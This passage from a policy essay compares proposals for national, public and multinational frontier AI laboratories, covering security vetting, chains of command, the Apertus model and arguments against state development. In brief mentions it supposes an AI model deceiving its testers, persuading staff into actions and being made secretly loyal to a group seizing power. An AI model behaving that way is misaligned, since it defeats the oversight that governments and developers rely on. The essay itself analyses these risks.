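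The Harrises asked officials across the government who should oversee such a project and settled on the Department of Energy, which has expertise in supercomputers, infrastructure and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that officials could run frontier research day to day. The Harrises would therefore have companies do the research and limit the department to general supervision and close monitoring of security, model safety and the chain of command.

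The Harrises expect a secure project to cost significantly more than $300 billion a year. The largest cloud companies expected to spend that much on infrastructure in 2025, and it is equal to nearly a fifth of the US government's annual discretionary spending. The Harrises propose that private investors keep paying for more capable models and share the profits from any that the project can safely sell. The government would pay for security, research on controlling the models, and oversight. Congress would provide this as "no-year" money, which a programme can carry over if it does not spend it, and would therefore lose some of its power over the budget.

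On these terms the project might not be fully government-run. If companies and their investors still chose which models to train, the state would protect the companies' secrets without gaining much control over their work.

Staff would have to accept intrusive checks. The Harrises want investigators to ask about employees' travel and where their relatives live, monitor employees' communications, and search their personal phones and laptops. They consider the ordinary Top Secret clearance process too slow and would rely partly on private firms for background checks.

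Many of the best researchers might not pass security vetting. One senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of the researchers at frontier laboratories were born abroad and that a fairly high proportion of employees were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers said that China pressures people through their relatives and targets people of Chinese ethnicity, including some US citizens. A project that treated ancestry as a warning sign could break discrimination law and exclude people who had done nothing wrong. The Harrises acknowledge that the project would face constitutional obstacles and lose talent. They suggest expanding a scheme that already lets US national laboratories employ foreign scientists.

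The data centres would need protection from sabotage as well as theft. Former special forces operators who visited one in November 2024 found that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. The published account redacts the method. A cheap modification would stop the simplest such attacks, but other weaknesses are harder to fix. Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that a spy can read from a distance, so secure servers must stand well away from the walls. Several teams studying whether existing data centres could meet this standard had tentatively concluded that they could not.

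The Harrises prefer new sites far from cities, where spying is harder and an attack would kill fewer bystanders. They also worry that municipal records and freedom of information requests could reveal too much. Restricting those records would hinder foreign spies, but also local people who wanted to know why a likely military target was being built nearby.

The Harrises want the project to carry out offensive operations against Chinese AI programmes from the beginning, because the operators they interviewed thought defence alone would fail. This would make outside scrutiny much harder, since they also want to integrate the project's research with its covert operations. University scientists could examine a laboratory's safety tests without learning anything about sabotage in China only if the project kept the two apart.

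### A chain of command modelled on nuclear weapons

The Harrises warn that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project could end up with more power than any leader in history. They look for a remedy in nuclear weapons policy, where governments have already had to design a system that combines speed and secrecy with democratic control.

In such a system, the government decides before a crisis who may take which decisions. The Harrises report that officers below the president can launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances, subject to further checks. An AI project might likewise let cyber operators take narrow decisions on the spot but send other decisions to someone more accountable to voters. Major decisions would need approval from several leaders, each responsible for a different aspect of the project, such as strategy, security or control of the models.

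Suppose the project wanted to train a model it expected to be much better at cyberattacks. The head of strategy might want to start immediately because China was catching up. The head of security might report no sign of a break-in, and the head of AI control might point out that the previous model had deceived its testers. If all three had to approve, the head of AI control could delay the training run. The Harrises have not settled how many approvals a decision should need, or which decisions are important enough to need them.

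The Harrises recognise that nuclear procedures are only a partial guide. The people who operate nuclear weapons choose little more than whether to fire and at what, but someone using an AI model can type any instruction. The project would therefore need to check the instructions as well as the identity of the person giving them. The Harrises would also forbid staff to work alone with a model that tests had rated highly persuasive, in case it talked them into something.

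The Harrises want oversight staff to speak directly and constantly to the technical researchers. Dozens of people in government and the laboratories had complained to them that companies filter what officials hear. Researchers would have a duty to report problems and legal protection for doing so. A former intelligence executive suggested an ombudsman for AI control, and the Harrises would give the ombudsman some authority over development and a direct line to the project's leaders.

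Almost everyone with a role in this system would work for the project, so they would be a weak check on a president and a project director who agreed with each other. The Harrises say the project must ultimately answer to elected representatives, and they want the US to commit publicly to being as transparent as it can, partly because this would attract allies. They do not specify which members of Congress would be briefed on the project, what independent auditors could see, or how to remove a leader whom a foreign power had compromised.

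Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials, and he hopes that a coalition of allied democracies would provide further checks. Otherwise he relies mainly on the institutions that already restrain the US government. This is less reassuring given his own argument that a chief executive could seize power without the employees' cooperation, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. A president might likewise no longer need the generals who can now block an illegal order by refusing to carry it out.

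The Commission's recommendation does not deal with oversight at all. It concerns contracts, money and priority for supplies.

### The forecasts and the record in 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre in about 2026 or 2027, after frightening demonstrations of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories. He forecast that the project would begin between late 2026 and 2028, a period that ends two years from now.

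He was broadly right about the mood. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) points out that the leaders of the major AI developers are calling for a slowdown and for regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll after the November midterms said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The national security agencies are also more involved, with the director of national intelligence now chairing the Super Intelligence Force.

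The government has accepted voluntary promises from the AI companies, but it has not publicly merged them or moved their researchers to a secure site. Baird finds that Congress and the president are far from agreeing on what the government's role should be, and she proposes a bipartisan commission to work on it. She also wants an immediate requirement for independent reviewers inside the companies, which is much closer to regulation than to a national project.

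Aschenbrenner thought that the discovery of Chinese infiltration would be a major trigger for a government project. In October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress responded by pushing for investigations and stricter controls on chip exports. This was an imperfect test of Aschenbrenner's prediction, because the allegations did not concern the theft of a model.

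The Harrises' choice of department looks better, because the Department of Energy already leads the Genesis Mission. However, that effort has none of the project's proposed command structure.

The Commission has since emphasised other technologies and kinds of competition. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030 and a government-owned, contractor-run drone factory. It also includes a recommendation on "advanced technology competition" with China, but the content is in a classified annex, so the public cannot tell whether it concerns AGI.

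In August 2026 the Commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, said that its most important recommendation was a national strategy for data, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The Commission's November report, *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (USCC, 2026), has one chapter on China's use of data and another on its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights.

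The interest in data reflects a different view of how China might gain an advantage. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a working group paper for the Commission, explains that Chinese factories produce valuable data as they use AI, and that open models reduce the computing this requires. China could therefore benefit greatly from AI without building AGI first, and an American AGI project would do little to prevent it.

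In April 2026 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, and described an effort covering everything from chips to applications (Chan, 2026). Policymakers can change their goals, and Chinese companies may have more ambitious ones. But if China is not racing to build AGI, the case for accepting so much haste and secrecy is much weaker. Congress would need good evidence on this point before it paid for a national project, and much of that evidence would be secret.

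## The case for an open public laboratory

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises would have taxpayers fund AI that very few of them could examine. Supporters of an open public laboratory think taxpayers should be able to read and use the results of research they fund, and have some say in what the laboratory does next.

Proposals for a public AI laboratory differ on who should own it. One country could build the laboratory and publish its models, several countries could share one, or a government could buy the companies that already lead the field. The proposals also vary widely in how much the laboratory would publish.

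### A public option for AI

In 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, argued for "public AI" in the United States. It wanted the government to own and run some computing, data and models alongside private ones, and to regulate dominant AI companies like utilities. Part of its argument was that relying on a few companies for vital technology weakens national security, because it leaves the government with little bargaining power over them.

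The Public AI Network, an international group of researchers and advocates, calls AI public only if everyone can use it, the people who run it answer to the public, and it stays in public hands permanently. By this standard, a company that gives its model away has not made it public, because the company can keep the next one to itself.

A public laboratory might be useful even if companies had better models. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the Tennessee Valley Authority's electricity prices to serve as a yardstick for judging private utilities. Officials who had trained a large model themselves would likewise know roughly what training costs and which precautions are practical, so they could tell when a company was exaggerating. They would learn less from a model several years behind the companies' best, because the newest systems might need different precautions.

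### What Switzerland built

Switzerland's Apertus, whose name is Latin for "open", is one of the most complete attempts so far to build AI this way. Researchers at the country's two federal universities of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano, using up to 4,096 of its 10,752 Nvidia AI chips at a time.

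Apertus came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Both learned from about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of the text was not in English. *Apertus*, the project's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the larger model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations to train. That is about a fifteenth of the threshold at which President Biden's order would have required a company to notify the US government.

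The team used only openly available text. It also removed pages collected in earlier crawls from any website whose owner had told AI companies' crawlers to stay away by January 2025. To stop Apertus from reciting its sources, the team left some tokens in each passage out of what it learned to predict. This worked well overall but failed for some books that appear online in several slightly different versions, because the method left out different tokens in each version and Apertus could learn the whole passage from the versions combined.

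The team released the model's weights under a permissive licence, along with copies saved during training, the training code, the data preparation scripts and the tests. They also published the charter of values they used to shape the model's answers and the standing instructions for its chatbot. The technical report describes problems such as slow file storage and a fault in Nvidia's software that made the chips' performance unpredictable. A company would have little reason to tell its competitors how to avoid such problems, but another public laboratory could save months by reading about them.

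The team compared Apertus with other models that anyone can download. OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open, meaning its developers published the training data and code as well as the weights. Meta and Alibaba released the weights of Llama and Qwen but not the training data.

| Test (per cent, higher is better) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
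|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Knowledge of different cultures (average of five tests) | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Hard mathematics problems (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |

Apertus had the best average of any fully open model on cultural knowledge, but it was well behind the companies' models in mathematics. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had an extra stage of training that improves mathematics and coding, and Apertus did not. Openness does not explain the whole gap, because OLMo, which is also fully open, did better in mathematics with fewer than half as many weights. None of these models was at the frontier even then, since the leading companies kept their best models to themselves.

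Ibrahim's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) reports that, a year after the launch, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times and found practical uses for it, but weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reports that version 1.5 can work with images and audio and is better at reasoning and using other software. Phoeniqs, a Swiss cloud company, runs it in Zurich and Basel, and the magazine expects it to appeal to banks and health companies that want full control of their AI within Switzerland. On the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website, the developers make the modest claim that it is competitive with top open models of the same size.

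Apertus is therefore good evidence that a public laboratory can publish almost everything and still make a model people use. It is weak evidence about whether an open laboratory could reach the frontier, because the Swiss team lacked the resources to try.

### An Apollo programme instead of a Manhattan Project

Supporters of an open programme in the United States cite a much larger precedent, the Apollo moon programme. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare, 2025), Chessen and Martell argue that the US-China Commission was wrong to choose the Manhattan Project as its model. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell was the first chief digital and AI officer at the Department of Defense. They calculate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of US economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. Unlike the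 Manhattan Project, Apollo was a public, civilian programme whose technology had many uses.

Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be useful across the whole economy, so they think a country will gain more from applying it widely than from inventing it first. People adopt technology they trust, and a secret military project would make them suspicious. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but many Americans associate it with weapons and invisible radiation, which greatly slowed its growth.

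Besides training a model, their programme would fund AI for schools and hospitals, approaches to AI that companies neglect, safety research, shared data and new power stations. It would also help small businesses adopt AI, much as government agricultural advisers help farmers adopt new methods. They want the United States to present the programme as a peaceful scientific effort, to reduce the risk of a military race with China.

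The comparison with Apollo is weaker on this last point. President Kennedy chose the moon landing to beat the Soviet Union, so a public civilian programme can still be part of a race. Rivals also have good reason to doubt peaceful intentions, because the same model can be used to write hospital software and to attack a power grid.

Apollo's record on accountability is more encouraging. When a fire killed three astronauts during a test in January 1967, NASA investigated and published its findings, and both houses of Congress held hearings. Senators also learned that, even in this open programme, NASA had withheld from Congress an earlier review criticising the spacecraft's main contractor. But the deaths and the contractor's identity were public, so legislators knew what to ask about.

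### A laboratory owned by several states

Few countries could afford an Apollo programme for AI on their own. Several could instead share a laboratory, as European countries do at CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Three proposals for such a laboratory differ on who would join, who would be in charge and what would keep the members together.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, addresses "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can cut them off or raise the price, but if they avoid it, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. *An Airbus for AI*, an earlier paper from the Public AI Network, compared buying access to closed models,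 adopting open ones and backing a national company. Abecassis and colleagues add a joint laboratory to these options and conclude that only this would provide frontier AI and independence at an affordable price.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States lead a partnership with its allies and leading companies. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, compares the partnership with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies help to pay and the United States gets the best access.

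*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes what a group of democracies would have to do to build frontier AI against American wishes. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote it just after the US government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. He gave the cost and structure of such a project in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

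| | Abecassis and colleagues | Belfield | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Bridge powers outside the US and China, with no fixed list | The US and allies such as the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands | The EU, Canada and Australia first, with the UK, Japan and South Korea welcome later |
| Money | Members contribute cash, computing, data or staff, perhaps in return for matching rights to the model | Governments, companies and large investors pay, starting with a pilot | About $500 billion over four years, mostly from national treasuries |
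| Decisions | Governments supervise managers who have day-to-day freedom, with no voting rule | The US decides after notifying or consulting the others | Each country's "czar" passes its wishes to a laboratory organised like a company |
| If a member leaves | No rule | Members may withdraw | Members pay everything on the first day and get no refund |
| Access to the model | Founders decide, probably through licences | Members get remote access or licensed copies | Members' governments and firms buy it, and perhaps customers elsewhere |

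Abecassis and colleagues are the most optimistic about resources. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But this includes people who left their home countries long ago for well-paid jobs in California, so we can't infer from it how many would return. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, and warn readers to treat these figures cautiously.

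Leicht's total is much higher because he budgets for a whole laboratory over four years, including about three million advanced chips. He expects the total to rise by at least $100 billion if governments take six months to begin. His coalition would still spend only about $125 billion a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* (2026) reports that five American companies expect to make capital investments of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI. It argues that a coalition of middle powers probably could not match this, but that separate national projects with budgets in the low billions would probably achieve little either.

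The coalition would also need American permission to buy the chips. Leicht suggests bargaining with things the United States needs, such as Korean computer memory and the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that allies first use this leverage together to get access to American frontier models, before committing fully to their own laboratory.

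Belfield's proposal avoids the chip problem by including the United States, but US allies would have little formal power. He considers unanimous decisions, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. Each could produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects Washington to insist on making the decisions itself. An ally's main protection would be its freedom to leave. The Netherlands could seriously threaten to do so because it can take its chip-making machines elsewhere, but a country that contributes only money would have much less leverage.

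Leicht's proposal makes leaving expensive because he expects the United States to tempt members away one at a time, for instance with data centres and exemptions from export controls. This would hold the coalition together, but a government that had already paid its full share could no longer threaten to withhold money if the laboratory behaved badly. It would need another way to discipline the managers, such as a vote to dismiss them. Leicht also proposes national czars who mostly stay out of the laboratory's way, which would let it move quickly but give governments little of this kind of control.

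Shared ownership makes a laboratory more open to the governments that own it. Belfield argues that the partners would have to tell each other when a large training run was about to start and how much computing power it would use, so a leader could not easily order one in secret. Each member's parliament could also ask questions about the money. But the partners could still agree to keep the public uninformed, and Belfield wants the US national security community to run the laboratory's security.

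None of these proposals is close to happening. Belfield ranks his partnership above a private or purely national project for legitimacy and safety, but below both for feasibility. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), a summary of the interview, reports that Leicht thinks his moonshot probably won't happen. For now, he would prefer that allies host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to their models.

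### Public ownership of existing companies

A government could take over an existing laboratory instead of building a new one. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 per cent public stake in AI companies, and that October the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalising them. The companies already have the researchers, chips and models that a new public laboratory would spend years trying to acquire. Public ownership would also give taxpayers a share of the profits.

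A stake in a company would give the government quite different powers from a takeover. Shares entitle their owner to part of the profits and usually to votes, but a shareholder with exactly half the votes can only block decisions, not force them through. Half the shares would give even less control at a company whose founders hold shares with extra votes, as they do at Meta and Alphabet. With full nationalisation, ministers could decide which models to train, and the company would become a government-run programme.

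Leicht objects that a government with shares in AI companies has a reason not to regulate them, because rules that reduce their profits also reduce its income. This resembles Matt Clifford's conflict of interest at ARIA, except that a government cannot resign as regulator. The government could give the shares to an independent fund, which would reduce the conflict but leave voters with less control over the companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rely on wide private shareholding instead.

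Full nationalisation would be difficult and expensive. Belfield estimates that the US government would have to pay trillions of dollars to buy the AI companies at market prices, or face fierce legal and political opposition if it took them for less. Much of the pay at these companies comes in shares, so a takeover below market price would also cost researchers a lot of money, and some would leave.

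Public ownership does not guarantee openness. The US government owns Los Alamos, but most Americans cannot find out what its weapons scientists are working on. A nationalised OpenAI might be as secret as the project Aschenbrenner describes. Anyone who wants public ownership for the sake of openness would also need a law stating what the company must publish.

### Open governance without open weights

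The main objection to an open laboratory is that it cannot recall a model after publishing the weights. A company that finds criminals using a model on its own computers can close their accounts, but it can do nothing about a copy on someone else's machine.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not solve this. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the weights of Apertus can remove such protections by training it further. They therefore filtered some harmful material out of the data before training, and left defence against jailbreaks to whoever deploys the model. They also tested by hand whether the model would help with weapons, and found nothing serious enough to delay its release. But a frontier model might contain far more dangerous knowledge, and its developers would have only one chance to decide correctly whether to release it.

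Leicht also objects to publishing a model only slightly behind the frontier. If an open laboratory stayed four months behind the leading American companies, terrorists and hostile states would get each new capability four months after the Americans did. That would leave the United States only four months to prepare its defences, and its companies only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it.

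This is a strong argument against releasing the most capable models, but not against releasing less capable ones. Chinese companies already publish capable models, and a public laboratory adds little danger if it releases a model no more useful to an attacker than those people can already download.

A public laboratory could keep its weights on guarded computers and still publish almost everything an ordinary citizen would need to judge it, including its purpose, its spending, the rules that it and its models follow, and how the models perform in tests. This kind of open governance is separate from open weights, and a laboratory can have either without the other. Most companies that publish weights, for example, reveal very little about their training data, and the public has no right to see their budgets.

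Several supporters of public AI already accept some limits on access to models. Chessen and Martell want a public programme but also want to protect expensive models from theft. Abecassis and colleagues assume that members would license their models, though they leave the choice to the founders. Belfield suggests letting people use the model remotely without holding a copy.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a rule that it will not offer a model to the public if the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Later, it reports that its new model can do this. If the laboratory offers the model anyway, any journalist can see that it has broken its own rule, and voters can ask the minister why. They don't need access to the model's weights or the laboratory's test questions about viruses.

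Publishing test results tells rivals something about what a country's AI can do. Belfield thinks this can be useful, and would even share redacted results with adversaries to reassure them that the project is not preparing a surprise attack. A laboratory could publish whether a model passed or failed a test and withhold the details that would help someone copy the dangerous behaviour.

Open governance is still a weaker guarantee than the full openness of Apertus, whose weights, data and code let outside scientists check the developers' claims for themselves. If a laboratory withholds these, scientists have to trust that it described its model truthfully and that the model it tested is the one officials are using. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who opposes secret AGI development, wants many more outside experts to be able to look for faults. A laboratory could invite some of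 them to test the model on its machines and let them publish their conclusions without its approval. It could also release older models in full once equally capable ones were freely available.

The laboratory would still be tempted to call an embarrassing test result too dangerous to publish. Someone outside it would therefore need access to the complete results and the power to order the release of anything the laboratory had no good reason to withhold.

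## The case against government as developer

An outside reviewer with those powers could just as well inspect a private company. Opponents of government-run AI therefore see no need for the state to build models itself. They argue that officials make poor developers, that a national project could provoke the conflict it is supposed to win, and that merging the companies would stop them checking one another. Some also think comparisons with the atomic bomb have misled people about what the state should do.

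### Officials as developers

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst in Washington, argues against government control on grounds of competence and liberty in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies, and "soft" versions such as Senator Sanders's proposed 50 per cent government stake or a profit-sharing agreement. When he wrote this in June, senior Trump officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about soft nationalisation.

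Thierer sees a market as a way to discover things that nobody knows in advance. Companies try different designs, customers choose between them, and investors stop funding the failures. Under public ownership, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. If they chose badly, there might be no competitor left to prove them wrong. Thierer also fears for free speech. People now get much of their information from chatbots, and a government that controlled the leading ones could influence what voters read about it.

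These are good reasons not to take over the whole industry, but they matter much less for a public laboratory that works alongside companies. Apertus gave customers another model to choose from and did not stop anyone from using Llama. DARPA's managers choose between technical approaches, but they can't stop other people from trying something else. Companies in a market also tend to discover only what someone will pay for. A company may earn very little by learning how to contain a dangerous model if its customers can't tell whether it has succeeded.

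Thierer would rather deal with the risks through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. General rules limit political abuse, since an official who wants to punish one company has to punish its competitors too. But avoiding government ownership is not enough to prevent such abuse. Four days after Thierer's article appeared, the US government forced a single company, in which it owned no stake, to withdraw its best models.

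### Would a national project provoke an attack?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build superintelligence first because he thinks it will decide wars. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. It accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and assumes that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

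On those assumptions, a government about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. Both sides also have reason to skimp on the work needed to keep the AI under control. Even if the winner avoided war and kept control of the AI, its government would have so much power that liberal democracy might not survive at home. All of these dangers grow as the winner's advantage becomes more decisive. Katzke and Futerman's shorter article in AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even.

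According to The Digital Speaker's blog post *AI's Manhattan Project?*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also warns that rivals might respond to an American project with cyberattacks and sabotage. The Harrises' plan for offensive operations against Chinese AI programmes makes this more believable, since Chinese planners could presumably target America's vulnerable data centres in the same way.

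Katzke and Futerman want governments to agree not to build superintelligence and to check that everyone complies. The summary of *The Manhattan Trap* claims that such an agreement would be enforceable because inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This seems doubtful, because companies train frontier models on the same kinds of chips, and often in the same data centres, that serve their ordinary customers.

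The argument also applies to private companies. If OpenAI were about to build something that would let the United States disarm China, the Chinese government would have the same reason to attack its computers. A national project adds an official declaration of intent. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not currently aiming for AGI, an American programme "dedicated to racing", as the US-China Commission put it, could persuade them to start.

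### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares a single Western project with several competing ones in more detail. The table summarises its reasoning.

| Issue | Main effect of merging the projects | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Nobody has a domestic rival to beat | Regulation could also slow a race, and competition encourages companies to publish safety work and examine each other's systems |
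| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead | China might pool its own chips, and bureaucracy might slow the Americans down |
| Theft of weights | Guards have fewer systems to protect and more money to do it | A more valuable target attracts more serious attacks, perhaps earlier |
| Concentration of power | One group controls the most capable models | The law could require the project to share its models and restrict its political activity |

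The effect on the race with China is hard to predict. Merging the companies could speed up the American project but slow the race, because a larger lead would leave more time for safety work. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months and remain ahead, while one with a two-month lead would risk losing it. However, politicians who had justified the merger by promising to beat China might find it very difficult to stop.

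It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer separate security systems that could fail, but some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, and a very large project might have more such weaknesses than several small ones combined. The government could also protect several companies without merging them, or require them to protect themselves. Forethought expects a merger to make theft harder for most criminals and smaller states, but is less sure about China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to keep trying.

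A single project would more clearly concentrate power. Competing developers employ people who understand each other's models and would benefit from exposing faults in them. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives other people access. The leaders of a single project could keep its best model to themselves. They would probably also be closer to the White House, because they wouldn't have to share the president's attention with rival developers. Forethought worries that a small group could then seize power, perhaps with a model secretly loyal to them.

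A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. For example, the law might let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought considers such rules less reliable than competition, because a company shares its models to survive, while a project would share them only as long as the government kept the rule.

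Forethought's researchers call the overall question very unclear, but their best guess is that merging projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They admit this could be wrong if the government can properly secure one project but not several. Their view also depends on the risk of catastrophe from people losing control of AI, which they put below 10 per cent. Barnett and Scher rate that risk as high. Someone who agrees with them has a good reason to want fewer developers, since each additional one is another chance for somebody to build an uncontrollable system.

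Some supporters of a merger say it will happen anyway because training is becoming so expensive. Forethought argues that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two equal projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Rising costs might therefore leave only a few developers, but not necessarily just one.

### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

Supporters of a national programme have taken a name and much of their inspiration from the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy.

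Gibbons first compares the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the head of an AI company, who can make a similarly personal decision to release a model. She finds the comparison useful on this point because it shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But a nuclear order causes harm directly, whereas a released model causes harm later, when large numbers of people misuse it. The Harrises' chain of command would control the release decision, but not what millions of users did with the model afterwards. The chain of command would be more useful for a model that the government kept to itself.

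Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that private companies have most of the people, intellectual property and investment in AI. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, by contrast built an industry that barely existed. A government that wanted the same control over AI would have to take that control from companies that already serve hundreds of millions of people.

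Being first may also matter less with AI than with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even one primitive nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI increases gradually. If so, a country with the second-best model would be at a disadvantage but not defenceless. This would weaken both the case for a crash programme and Katzke and Futerman's warning that a state losing the race would have to attack.

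The name can also make a programme seem more legitimate than it is. CAFE, a legal and political commentary site, complains that officials use Manhattan Project rhetoric to promote the Genesis Mission while bypassing Congress and leaving the commercial terms undecided. The original project, by contrast, built a government-owned bomb for a war that Congress had declared.

Defenders of the comparison can make the more modest claim that the government could do much of what the army did for the Manhattan Project's scientists, without designing a model itself. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* emphasises that the army built the secret cities, guarded them and handled the logistics. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and is not arguing for leaving AI to the companies.

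### Regulated companies and open investment

The obvious alternative is to let companies build frontier models under stricter rules. Forethought suggests, for instance, that a central body might have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. The United States already has a lot of control over defence contractors it does not own. It is their main customer, vets their staff, and places its own employees in their factories to check the work. Similar inspectors at an AI company could see problems for themselves, which would help address the Harrises' complaint that companies filter what officials hear.

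*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes combining regulation with much wider ownership. People and governments around the world, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares in the companies developing AGI. The companies' home government would still regulate them and could stop them from releasing a model or even developing a more advanced one. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several, though people often associate the proposal with a single company.

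His most detailed example does involve one American company, called AGI Corp. Anyone could buy its Class A shares, with one vote each. Class B shares would have 10 votes and Class C shares 1,000, and AGI Corp might sell these only to citizens of countries that had accepted rules for responsible AI. No country could own more than perhaps 20 per cent. The government might help AGI Corp to absorb its competitors, but that would remove the advantages of having several developers.

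Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrations, but control of the company would depend heavily on such details. If Class C made up 1 per cent of the shares and Class A the rest, the Class C owners would have about 91 per cent of the votes, so millions of people could own part of the company and have almost no say in it.

Bostrom argues that his model would still be fairer to the world than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. The improvement is fairly small, and not everyone would benefit. A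 wealthy investor in Singapore would gain influence, but an American with no savings would lose the equal vote that a democratic national project is supposed to provide.

The strongest part of the proposal is its division of power. Company and government could each obstruct the other, and investors would have a financial reason to resist a takeover. Bostrom would strengthen their position with treaties and by placing some data centres abroad. He also suggests that the computers might run only while enough participating countries sent regular coded messages. That could deter the US government from seizing the company, but it would also let foreign governments shut down a service Americans relied on.

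Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI suddenly starts improving very quickly. Officials might then need to meet constantly with the leaders of the company developing it, work inside the company, or form a partnership with it. This arrangement could easily turn into a government-run programme with private shareholders.

Selling shares to the public could make a company more open, because stock market rules require it to disclose information and protect whistleblowers. Bostrom treats these rules mainly as burdens, and suggests listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda if the American ones are too demanding. Anyone who supports his model for the sake of accountability should reject an offshore listing.

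### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful Mythos 5 model. Fable's safeguards passed sensitive requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

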